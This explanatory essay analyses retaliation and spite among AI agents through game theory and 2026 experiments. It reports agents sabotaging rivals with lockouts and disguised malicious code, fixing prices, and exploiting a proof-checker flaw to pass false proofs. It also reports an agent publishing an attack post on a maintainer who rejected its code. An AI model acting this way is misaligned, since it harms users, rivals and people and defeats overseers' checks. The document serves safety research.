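Suppose users keep the agents that score highest in prisoner's dilemmas of exactly ten rounds, with the payoffs from the first example (3, 0, 5 and 1). Four simple strategies roughly match the habits described above: tit-for-tat players, constant defectors, passive cooperators, which never retaliate, and late defectors, which play tit-for-tat for nine rounds and always defect in the tenth. The table shows the row player's total payoff.

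| | Passive cooperator | Tit-for-tat | Late defector | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive cooperator | 30 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 27 | 9 |
| Late defector | 32 | 32 | 28 | 9 |
| Constant defector | 50 | 14 | 14 | 10 |

In a population of passive cooperators and constant defectors, the defectors always earn more. Tit-for-tat players earn more than constant defectors once they make up more than about 6% (1/17) of the population, so selection can spread retaliation in this game. But late defectors earn at least as much as tit-for-tat players against every opponent, and more against all but constant defectors. Selection by score would therefore preserve retaliation but remove the last-round cooperation that Claude Opus 4.6 often shows. Agents that began defecting in round nine would then outscore the late defectors, and cooperation could gradually unravel from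 the last round backward.

This calculation assumes that each pair stays together for the whole match. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, which found that repeating a game supported cooperation among language models less well when their partners varied. The threat of retaliation might therefore be weaker in a market where agents often change partners than it is in the table.

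### Strategies passed between generations

In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested whether cooperation could develop over generations of language-model agents. Their agents played a game in which a donor gives up resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors had some information about how recipients had treated others. After each generation, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' written strategies before writing their own.

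Populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could spend their own resources to reduce a recipient's, the Claude populations earned still more, but the other two did not benefit. This is the best evidence so far that costly punishment can help a population of language-model agents under selection. However, a higher average score does not show that punishers earned more than their neighbours. Agents that left the punishing to others (second-order free riders) may have benefited just as much. All three models are now old.

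In 2025, Richard Willis and colleagues had language models write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing one move at a time. They asked for aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies, then simulated populations in which each strategy's rules stayed fixed and the higher-scoring kinds became more common. Whether aggression or cooperation did better depended on which language model had written the strategies. The results do not show whether retaliators spread, because a cooperative strategy may retaliate, as tit-for-tat does, and an aggressive one may attack without provocation.

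Evolutionary tournaments come closer to answering this question. Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in repeated prisoner's dilemmas against classic strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Models and strategies that scored well gained copies in later stages. Each copy used the same model or fixed strategy as its original, so selection could change how common a model was but not how it behaved. The language models consistently survived and sometimes spread.

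Payne and Alloui-Cros found that Google's models retaliated against defectors and exploited cooperators. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile populations, with disastrous results. Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to resume cooperation after a partner exploited it. The results for OpenAI's models fit the calculation above, in which cooperators that never retaliate lose to defectors. Google's models also raised their scores by exploiting cooperators, so their results do not show how much retaliation helped them.

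*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* combines costly punishment with learning from successful peers. Its agents harvest a shared resource that regrows, such as fish in a lake. In the version with simple rule-based agents, an agent can copy a richer peer's harvesting effort, tendency to inspect others and preferred limit on harvests, but not its tendency to punish the violators it finds. When the experimenters switched punishment off partway through a run, cooperation collapsed sooner.

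The language-model agents instead decide each round whether to punish, after seeing how some of their peers have fared. Groups that saw this information but had no shared rule lasted 17.6 rounds on average, hardly longer than the 16.2 rounds of groups with neither the information nor a rule. One reason may be that agents imitated peers who succeeded by overharvesting. The paper reports how long groups survived, which does not show whether punishers became more common.

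The simulation of 512 users that Willis and colleagues published in 2026 cannot answer the question either, because its players could not retaliate against specific individuals. None of these experiments has shown that agents that give up some of their own payoff to punish others become more common relative to similar agents that do not.

Distrust, however, can pass from one game to the next without any selection. In Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment, some groups first played short games in which defection was the usual outcome. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote lessons from these games, advising later agents to expect defection and to defect early. In the ten-round public goods game that followed, 62% of the agents' reasoning showed what Madmoun and Lahlou call learned pessimism. These agents earned 27% less than agents that had played no earlier games.

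Other groups played the same sequence of games but received bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully. Fewer than 5% of their reasoning traces showed the same pessimism, and these groups earned 19% more than agents that had played no earlier games. The written lessons therefore caused the damage, and a shared memory file could have the same effect in a working team. The lessons made agents expect defection, but Madmoun and Lahlou do not show that the lessons made agents more eager to punish it.

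### How much depends on the prompt and the model

Small changes in how a game is presented can affect an agent's behaviour as much as a partner's defection does. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, reversing the order in which the prompt listed the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) compared English and Vietnamese versions of the same games in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, and found that the wording sometimes had as strong an effect as the choice of model. Researchers therefore cannot treat an agent's rate of retaliation in one experiment as a fixed trait.

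Models may also repeat what they have learned about a famous game. Bin Tareaf changed the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always gave a higher payoff than defecting. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but still defected in 32% of last rounds. Many people also defect at the end of the ordinary game.

The ultimatum game produced a similar result when Bin Tareaf gave responders 40 points for rejecting an offer. A payoff-maximising responder would have rejected every offer below 40, but Qwen3-32B rejected only those up to 30. It accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was close to the third of the total below which people often reject offers. When a language model gives up points to reject an offer, it may therefore be repeating what it memorised about how people punish. Payne and Alloui-Cros tried to make memorised play less useful by varying the chance that a match would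 end after each round.

The stakes in these games are only numbers in a prompt. Huynh and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1 or 10, which leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged, and found that cooperation changed with the size of the payoffs. They also trained a program to recognise four standard strategies in the models' moves. These did not include grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. After that first defection, a model playing grim trigger could look like one that had always defected.

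Results also go out of date quickly. Payne and Alloui-Cros described OpenAI's models as highly cooperative and Google's as ruthless. Affonso later found nearly the opposite among smaller models, with Gemini 3 Flash cooperating 56.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. OpenAI's older GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and its larger GPT-5.4 48.4%. Affonso ran only one trial of the most advanced models for each combination of game and opponent, so the figure for each of those models is imprecise. None of these experiments includes Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs has tested in its vending machine simulations.

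## What do agents do to rivals and rule-breakers in open-ended tasks?

In the games described so far, experimenters gave agents a short list of moves that included defecting or punishing. An agent working on a real server has no such list, so it must judge for itself whether another agent has wronged it and find its own way to respond. In experiments from 2026, agents in this position sabotaged their rivals, fixed prices with them and reported them for cheating. Some of this was probably retaliation, but no experiment has shown that any of it was revenge.

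### Three agents and one program

Anthropic based its experiment with the three Claude copies on behaviour it had seen in real deployments. Each copy had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the Python program was on a fourth. The copies' instructions named different languages, so they could not all succeed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

A conflict of this kind can start innocently. One agent installs its version, and another replaces it, as its own instructions require. The first agent mistakes this for deliberate obstruction, so it protects its version and disrupts the rival's. This creates the deliberate conflict that the first agent thought it was already in. In Anthropic's runs, the agents went on to disable each other's accounts, automatically shut down each other's programs and write malicious code that copied itself or passed as another agent's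 work.

Forgiveness would have ended the feud between the two tit-for-tat players described earlier, but here an agent that forgave its rivals still could not finish its task while they continued with theirs.

Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all agreed on a resolution. With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

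Mythos 5 agents were not peaceful throughout, despite the 98% figure. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action sooner.

Agents often reached a truce after realising that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They apologised in files or in notes attached to their code, removed their malicious programs and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a hidden program it had left running.

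In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the other two agents gave up the work their users had assigned them. So a truce can end the sabotage and still leave users with a result they did not ask for.

Anthropic attributes the worst escalation to the older models' failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. However, it tested each model only against copies of itself, and copies tend to act alike. When Anthropic had copies play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. Copies willing to make peace may likewise do so together. A Mythos 5 agent might have more trouble reaching a truce with two Sonnet 4.6 agents than with copies of itself.

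### Retaliation or removing an obstacle?

A lockout may be retaliation, or only a way to stop further interference. Some of the agents' reasoning fits the second explanation. The Mythos Preview agent that considered revoking its rivals' access called the step "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed this against an endless conflict that would make the program unusable. An agent seeking revenge would not normally count harm to its rivals as a drawback. The disguised attacks are also poor evidence of deterrence, because a rival that blames someone else for the damage cannot learn to stay away from the agent that caused it.

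The truces are harder to explain if the agents only wanted to remove obstacles. A rival with conflicting instructions is as much of an obstacle as a hostile one, yet agents often stopped attacking once they understood that their instructions conflicted. Perhaps they had been willing to harm their rivals only because they thought the rivals had wronged them. Or they may have decided that force would not settle the conflict and that a human should settle it.

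We cannot use these episodes to distinguish between the explanations, because an agent that had already caused damage was also likely to cause more. An experimenter could separate past damage from future interference. Suppose the TypeScript agent has repeatedly overwritten the Rust agent's work but has permanently lost access. The Go agent has done no damage but is about to install its version. The table shows how we would expect the Rust agent to act under each motive, if it can still harm both.

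| Motive | TypeScript agent | Go agent |
|---|---|---|
| Revenge | Harms it, even in secret | Leaves it alone |
| Deterrence | Harms it only if others will find out | Warns it, or makes an example of the TypeScript agent |
| Removing an obstacle | Leaves it alone | Locks it out |

Agents can also block each other without targeting anyone. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. To get their own jobs through, they flooded it with up to 30 requests a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent whose job never ran might easily conclude that somebody was obstructing it.

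### Rivals that can all gain

The agents in the migration experiment had incompatible goals. Anthropic also tested rivals that could all benefit from leaving each other alone. It put three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheapest firm. Every agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded by matching each other's publicly listed prices to the penny.

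The threat of a price war could hold such an agreement together. Suppose n sellers share a total profit of π equally in each round. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes almost all of π once, but then earns nothing because they all cut their prices to cost. If w is the chance of another round, keeping to the agreement pays when

(π/n) / (1 − w) ≥ π, or w ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The expected number of rounds must be at least the number of sellers, so w must be at least 67% with three sellers and 87.5% with eight.

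Anthropic does not describe any seller breaking the agreement, so the experiment does not show whether the others would have responded with a price war. The agents may have kept prices high only because copies of one model tend to choose similar prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, where Claude models also fixed prices, some did threaten sellers that broke the agreement.

### Reporting the cheats

An agent that breaks a rule may provoke others even if they are not competing with it. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes an example from a Google DeepMind paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. The researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could write on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library of accepted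 proofs. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that cheaters would receive no credit.

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a group of AI agents working on a set of problems, where the first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else. The group solved 37 problems in the first hour. One agent then found a flaw that let it replace hard statements with trivial ones without the automatic checker detecting the change. The system added its false proofs to the library, where other agents studied and copied the method. Some agents also shared it in private messages. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

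Nine agents cheated readily, and five more did so after holding back at first. Another 24 became whistleblowers, while 62 never noticed the cheating. Almost two thirds of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw objected to its use. The groups overlap, since at least two of the agents that cheated also reported the flaw and proposed fixes.

The five agents that started cheating late had good reason to think that nobody would punish them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* quotes one as reasoning that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Honest agents also kept losing problems to faster cheaters. In the public goods game, defection likewise becomes profitable once there are too few punishers.

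The whistleblowers responded in several ways:

- An agent called prover-beta found the trick after losing a difficult problem. It told three others, "I am appalled to inform you that we have been swindled!" It also filed bug reports and stopped working until the organisers restored the integrity of the system.
- Another, prover-rho, confirmed that the flaw was real but refused to exploit it. It posted a public warning, reported the flaw and left the simulation.
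- Others demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems.

Nobody had asked the agents to police each other, and The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. But the whistleblowers could not remove false proofs, block the cheats or penalise them, and nobody monitored the channel that received their complaints during the run. The 24 whistleblowers therefore failed to stop 14 cheats. The researchers recommend giving such groups of agents graduated sanctions, which start mild and become harsher if the offence continues.

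Prover-beta's refusal to work was retaliation in the broad sense, because it withdrew cooperation. It was also badly aimed, since honest agents could no longer learn from prover-beta's proofs and the cheats had one fewer competitor. The demands to take credit away from cheats are closer to third-party punishment, though an agent gave up very little by making them.

It is unclear why the agents made these demands. They may have thought that the cheats deserved to lose their credit, or that losing it would deter others. Honest agents would also get another chance at the problems if the organisers reopened them. Prover-phi, one of the agents that made these demands, guessed that it was in an alignment test, so it may have been trying to please the testers. Several agents proposed a stricter checker, which would prevent further cheating without making the existing cheats suffer. None of the agents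 could harm a cheat, so the study cannot show how harsh they would have been, or whether they would have stopped once the flaw was fixed.

### Societies that can vote an agent out

Emergence, an AI company, runs simulated towns in which agents can penalise each other. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of one town, each with ten agents, that ran for 15 days. The agents could talk, trade, steal, hit each other and burn buildings, although the town's rules prohibited theft, violence and arson. A proposal with 70% of the vote could penalise an agent or remove it for good. Agents also died if they ran out of energy.

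| Model running the agents | Alive after 15 days | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Rose steadily throughout |
| Mixture of all four models | 3 of 10 | Rose quickly, then levelled off |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Few |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | Rose rapidly until all the agents were dead, within four days |

The crime counts do not show who started each conflict. Two agents that each hit the other fifty times add as much to the total as a hundred unprovoked attacks. Emergence has released its logs, so other researchers could check whether victims later attacked their attackers.

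Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the general pattern was consistent, but the published figures come from one representative run of each. They also found that agents in the mixed town behaved differently from agents using the same model in a town without other models. That difference supports the doubt about Anthropic's truces, because a model that is peaceful among its own copies may not stay peaceful among other models.

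In September 2026 Emergence announced a second simulation. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents in one scenario voted to "kill" another agent after accepting false information without checking it. The account comes from Emergence itself, which deliberately exposed the agents to phishing and misinformation in this demonstration. Barkley does not say how often such votes happened or what the agent had allegedly done, so the vote may not have been a punishment.

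### The maintainer who refused an agent's code

The best-documented attack by a deployed agent on someone who had refused it was against a human, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib. In February 2026 he rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had created this task as practice for new programmers.

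The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. In it, the agent accused him of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had rejected the code because AI agents were unwelcome, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Willison (2026), a programmer writing at the time, noted that the agent replied to the rejection with a link to the post.

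It is less certain that the agent acted on its own. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* uses the public record of the agent's activity to show that it published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work that continued day and night. The Decoder reports that the agent's anonymous operator later came forward and claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before publication. Nobody has verified this. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the post or prompted it directly in a chat.

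The operator also published the agent's personality file. The file contained instructions to have strong opinions, to push back and not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and it included one not to be unpleasant to people. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared. If the operator's account is true, general encouragement to stand its ground may be enough to lead an agent to retaliate against a person.

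The post punished Shambaugh for his decision and pressured him to reverse it. He thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code, in which case the attack was a way to remove an obstacle. The agent later apologised and kept submitting code to other projects without attacking anyone else. This is some evidence against a lasting tendency to take revenge, but by then the operator had told it to act more professionally. The attack did some damage, since about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent.

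### Which of these agents would selection keep?

None of these studies selects agents over generations. Anthropic and DeepMind did not replace agents based on how well they did. In Emergence's towns, agents could die and a successful proposal could create new ones, but none of the five towns added any. The results show how existing models behave, but not whether that behaviour would become more common under selection.

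Whether selection would favour force depends on how a developer scored the agents. Suppose a developer repeated the migration experiment and gave an agent one point if the program was running in its language at the end. If one of three equally matched agents locked out the others, they would average a third of a point each. If all three apologised, restored the original program and waited for a human, they would get nothing, so selection by this score would favour force over that kind of truce. Mythos 5's contests also produce one winner in three, so they would score the same as lockouts unless the developer also took the sabotage into account.

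A developer that trusted the automatic checker in DeepMind's study would have favoured the cheats. If the 14 cheats produced all 34 false proofs, they averaged 2.4 each in 27 minutes, while the whole group had averaged 0.37 genuine proofs per agent in the previous hour. Agents that stopped work in protest could not have added to their scores. Both the agent that discovered the flaw and prover-rho had recorded the flaw in their memory files. Developers who passed on only the top scorers' files would probably give new agents the instructions for cheating without prover-rho's reasons for refusing.

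## How could retribution between AI agents cause serious harm?

The agents in these experiments damaged software, raised prices and attacked one programmer's reputation. Macé and colleagues describe two ways spiteful agents, including vengeful ones, could do much greater damage. Such agents may be more willing to accept a conflict that hurts both sides, because they want the other side to be hurt. They may also inflict harm for its own sake when there is nothing left to fight over.

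The first mechanism occurs only when two agents can hurt each other and would both gain from a settlement, but something stops them from reaching one. The second needs just a vengeful agent with enough power over a target it blames.

### Bargaining after a wrong

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that under very broad conditions, there is some settlement that two rational sides both prefer to a costly fight. In his example, two people can agree on how to divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Each can expect $50 − $20 = $30 from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon makes an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Vengeful agents are close to this exception because they enjoy the harm a fight does to the other side.

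A small extension of the example illustrates the effect, though it is not an estimate for any real system. Agents A and B divide a prize of 1, with s going to A and 1 − s to B. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the whole prize and loses k, so each expects ½ − k. Each agent also subtracts θ times the other's payoff from its own utility. A therefore accepts a settlement if

s − θ(1 − s) ≥ (1 − θ)(½ − k), which simplifies to s ≥ ½ − k(1 − θ)/(1 + θ).

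The same condition applies to B's share, so the range of settlements that both accept has a width of

2k(1 − θ)/(1 + θ).

If only one of them is vengeful, the width is 2k/(1 + θ). The table uses k = 0.2, as in Fearon's example.

| θ | Range if both are vengeful | Range if only one is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

At θ = 1, an agent welcomes the other's loss as much as it minds an equal loss of its own, so it is indifferent to a fight in which both lose the same amount. Two such agents would accept only an exactly even split, and would be just as willing to fight.

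A generally spiteful agent's θ is always high, which gives its partners and developer a chance to notice, but a retributive agent's θ stays near zero until it believes that another has wronged it. Its θ therefore rises just when there is a dispute to settle, and this makes settling harder. Suppose two agents share a server and would both accept any division of its time between 30–70 and 70–30. If one overwrites the other's work, the victim's θ rises to 0.5, and the range of divisions both would accept shrinks from 0.40 of the server's time to 0.27. If the victim responds with a lockout and the other agent takes that as a wrong too, the range shrinks to 0.13.

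The formula assumes that an agent is equally satisfied whether the other agent loses a given amount in a settlement or in a fight. An agent that wanted to be the one to inflict the loss would accept fewer settlements, and one that an apology could satisfy would accept more.

Agents that knew each other's limits could still find a settlement within a narrow range. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives three main reasons why rational agents might fail to settle. They may have private information they don't want to disclose, be unable to commit to keeping an agreement, or have already made incompatible commitments. Spite makes all three more dangerous because it leaves fewer outcomes that both sides prefer to conflict.

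For example, suppose the agents misjudge their chances of winning, and the proposed split is equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.15 of an even one. If neither agent is vengeful, both accept every proposal, but if both have θ = 0.5, one or the other rejects 56% of them. If every rejection leads to a fight in which the pair loses 0.4, their average loss per proposal is 0.22, more than a fifth of the prize.

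A vengeful reputation can also prevent fights. Ramos-Mercado's *Reasons for Peace* models combatants that may make inflexible demands because of motives such as vengeance. Either the weaker side gives in at the start to avoid conflict, or the two sides wear each other down until news arrives from the battlefield, and they may keep fighting even then.

### When harm is the goal

Damage from a failed negotiation is a by-product, and it should stop once one side has won or given up. An agent that values the harm itself has no such reason to stop, and its victory may even make things worse for the loser, because the loser can no longer fight back.

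How much harm a retributive agent does depends on its power as well as its motive. In Friedman and Singh's model, an agent with a vengefulness of 0.6 gives up 0.6 of its own payoff to inflict harm. If each unit of harm reduces its payoff by 0.5, it inflicts 1.2 units. If better tools cut that reduction to 0.005, it inflicts 120 units. An agent could therefore do a hundred times as much harm without becoming any more vengeful.

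The exact figure depends on the model's assumption that further harm always brings some satisfaction. An agent that wanted only to take back what it had lost would stop once it had done so, however easy further harm became. So whether a powerful agent's desire for revenge has a limit may matter more than how strong that desire is.

Clifton describes a disposition with no such limit, called unforgivingness. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept anything less than its preferred settlement. If two such agents want different settlements, they behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to. Clifton thinks it quite unlikely that this case will occur, or that an agent will simply minimise another's utility. Milder versions could still make settlements harder to reach.

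### What could enlarge the harm

People take revenge too, and their feuds waste much of what cooperation earns. Several features of AI agents could make the damage greater.

A retributive agent can punish an innocent target because it reacts to what it believes happened. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 messages a day and mistakes one in 10,000 for a deliberate wrong. It will have a false grievance about every ten days, and a group of 100 such agents will have about ten a day. If an agent retaliates, the innocent target then has a real grievance.

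Human supervision may not catch such errors. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

AI agents could retaliate against each other faster than people can follow. Two agents that each took ten seconds to retaliate would exchange 360 blows in an hour. The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 did not involve revenge, but it shows how far automated reactions can go before people understand them. The market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading algorithms reacted to one another. Hammond and colleagues note that, according to later studies, the algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

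Copies of an AI agent with the same disposition could all retaliate at once. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many AI agents, which could then fail in the same way. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of responding vengefully to some event. If their responses are independent, about ten will retaliate, and a mass response is very unlikely. If all 1,000 are copies that respond alike, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none will retaliate and a 1% chance that all will.

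Shared dispositions also make settlements harder to reach. Suppose 10% of agents would have θ = 1 in a given dispute. Both sides would then have θ = 1 in only 1% of disputes if their dispositions are independent, but in 10% if they are copies of the same model. But copies may also understand each other more easily, which may have helped the Mythos 5 agents reach their truces.

Anderson sees signs of correlated failure in the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. However, the agents that found the group's message board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another. Anderson also suggests that something in a shared environment, such as a company's codebase, could make many agents misbehave at once. That could happen even if none of them had a hostile goal that persisted across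 situations. Vengefulness would fit this pattern because it appears only after a perceived wrong, so developers who tested for persistent hostile goals could miss it.

**Harm to third parties.** An agent may know which company's software damaged its work but not which copy was responsible. It might then block all of that company's agents and the customers who depend on them. Human revenge can widen in a similar way. *Blood Revenge in Civil War* argues that when avengers become less selective, violence spreads to the wider community and more people die. It adds that armed groups may attack a fighter's relatives to deter desertion.

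**Enforcement of harmful norms.** Punishment can also do harm when the threat of it works and no fight breaks out. Suppose eight sellers in a cartel split a profit of 80 per round equally. A seller that undercuts the others takes nearly all of the profit, a gain of about 70. In the last round before the market closes, the threat of a future price war can't deter it. But if each of the other seven would take revenge by inflicting a loss of more than 10, undercutting would be unprofitable even then. The cartel holds, and customers keep paying too much. Vengeful agents could enforce other harmful norms in the same way.

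### Would a less vengeful agent be exploited?

Retaliation also protects agents and their users. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) discusses how others may use threats to try to coerce AI agents that make decisions for people, which could drive those people out of a market. Threats should be more tempting against an agent known never to retaliate.

A less vengeful agent may also get worse terms. Suppose that B, which cares only about its own payoff, makes A a take-it-or-leave-it offer in the bargaining model. To avoid a fight, B has to offer about 0.43 if it can see that A has θ = 0.5, but only about 0.30 if it can see that A has θ = 0. Removing A's vengefulness would therefore reduce the offer A gets by about 0.13.

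Research on toughness in bargaining supports this concern. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* shows that a bias towards toughness can survive selection, because opponents who observe it may adjust in the tough bargainer's favour. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) finds that "irrationally" tough actors get better bargains but also have more wasteful conflict.

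Macé and colleagues expect a less spiteful AI to lose little in this way, because other agents may not observe its preferences or may already be committed. The bargaining model shows when that expectation would hold.

Suppose B cannot tell which agents are vengeful, but knows that a share q of them have θ = 0.5 and the rest have θ = 0. If B offers 0.43, everyone accepts and B keeps 0.57. If B offers 0.30, it keeps 0.70 when A is not vengeful, but gets 0.30 from a fight when A is vengeful. The lower offer earns B an average of 0.7 − 0.4q, so B prefers the higher offer as long as q is more than one third. In that case, a developer with a small share of the market could remove vengefulness from its agents without getting them worse terms.

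If many developers did this and q fell below one third, B would switch to the lower offer, and the remaining vengeful agents would reject it. No offers lead to fights when half of the agents are vengeful, but a fifth of offers do when a fifth of the agents are. Partly removing vengefulness could therefore cause more conflict than leaving it alone. If no agent were vengeful, the fights would stop, and agents that made offers as often as they received them would average half the prize. Agents that mostly received offers would still do worse than before.

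*On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) likewise finds that visibility matters when one side makes an offer and the other can only accept or reject it. Selection eliminates toughness in this game as long as the proposer does not directly observe the other side's commitment to reject low offers. But in another game where both sides make demands, toughness survives and can waste almost all of the gains.

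Macé and colleagues also point out that reducing spite is most likely to matter if attempts to align AI systems with human wishes fail. In that case, people have little reason to mind if the misaligned AI gets worse deals. Overall, Macé and colleagues think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

### Would developers keep vengeful agents?

The best reason to expect strong vengefulness to remain rare is probably that developers mostly want agents that are useful and follow instructions. An agent that spends its user's money on punishing a supplier is a poor product, and customers can switch to another one. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, its newer models also made peace more often than older ones.

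Yet developers also want agents that others can't cheat, and Anthropic linked training for this to some of Claude's misconduct in the vending machine simulations. Anderson worries that agents trained to withstand exploitation may also hold more firmly to their current goals, which would make them harder for people to correct.

Obedience does not prevent conflict either. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents aligned with different people can still fight if those people's interests diverge. An obedient agent might also take revenge because its owner told it to.

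More capable agents might be better at avoiding fights. Clifton suggests that they could let rivals inspect copies of them to verify their intentions, or jointly build a successor bound by a treaty. But AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can do either. An agent in a close race may also be unwilling to spend time making itself easier to inspect. Better ways to make commitments could even increase the damage if they led agents to commit more often to carrying out threats.

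### From server disputes to catastrophe

Researchers have observed AI agents escalating conflicts, but on a small scale and mostly in simulations. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Rivera and others in which language models controlled eight simulated countries. All five models escalated, even when the scenario began neutrally and peaceful options were available. These models are now old, and escalation can come from fear or ambition as well as revenge. Likewise, the agents in the Anthropic experiment may have been removing obstacles rather than taking revenge. The evidence shows that AI agents can turn a dispute into a destructive contest, but it doesn't show that any of them valued the destruction.

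The bargaining models support the narrower claim that settlements become harder to reach if agents value their rivals' losses and this is not enough to make the rivals give in. We cannot determine from these models how large θ would be in a real system, or whether it would be above zero.

Claims about catastrophe also depend on conjectures about far more capable systems. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that such a system might change its own goals to become better at making threats or resisting blackmail. This would work only if others could at least partly observe those goals. A system could then come to value revenge even though its developers never trained it to.

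Threats may be most dangerous when nobody can call them off. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Hammond and colleagues use it to show how a commitment made for deterrence can become dangerous when there is little chance to override it. If deterrence had failed, the launch could no longer have protected anyone. A powerful AI with a fixed desire for revenge would pose a similar danger, and it might also misjudge who had attacked.

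Macé and colleagues argue that conflict between AIs could greatly reduce the value of the future if at least one of them was acting on human wishes. If none was, people would lose out whether or not the AIs fought. Macé and colleagues also say that spite could make well-aligned AIs less willing to form alliances against misaligned ones.

The worst possibility Macé and colleagues raise is that an AI system might deliberately create suffering because it values suffering. For retribution to lead to this on a large scale, a system would have to acquire a lasting desire to make wrongdoers suffer and keep it through later training. It would also need to blame beings that can suffer, such as people, and gain enough power over them that nobody could stop it. Macé and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is, but they consider it worth some effort to prevent because certain changes to training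 may require few resources, and because a system that acquired such a goal could keep it indefinitely.

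## How can agents deter wrongdoing without becoming vengeful?

An agent that never retaliates invites exploitation, but one that values the harm itself may keep punishing when there is nothing left to protect. The aim is to keep the sanctions that deter wrongdoing and remove any desire for the harm they cause. Hammond and colleagues consider vengefulness a crude way to sustain cooperation and think punishments calibrated to avoid needless losses would probably work better.

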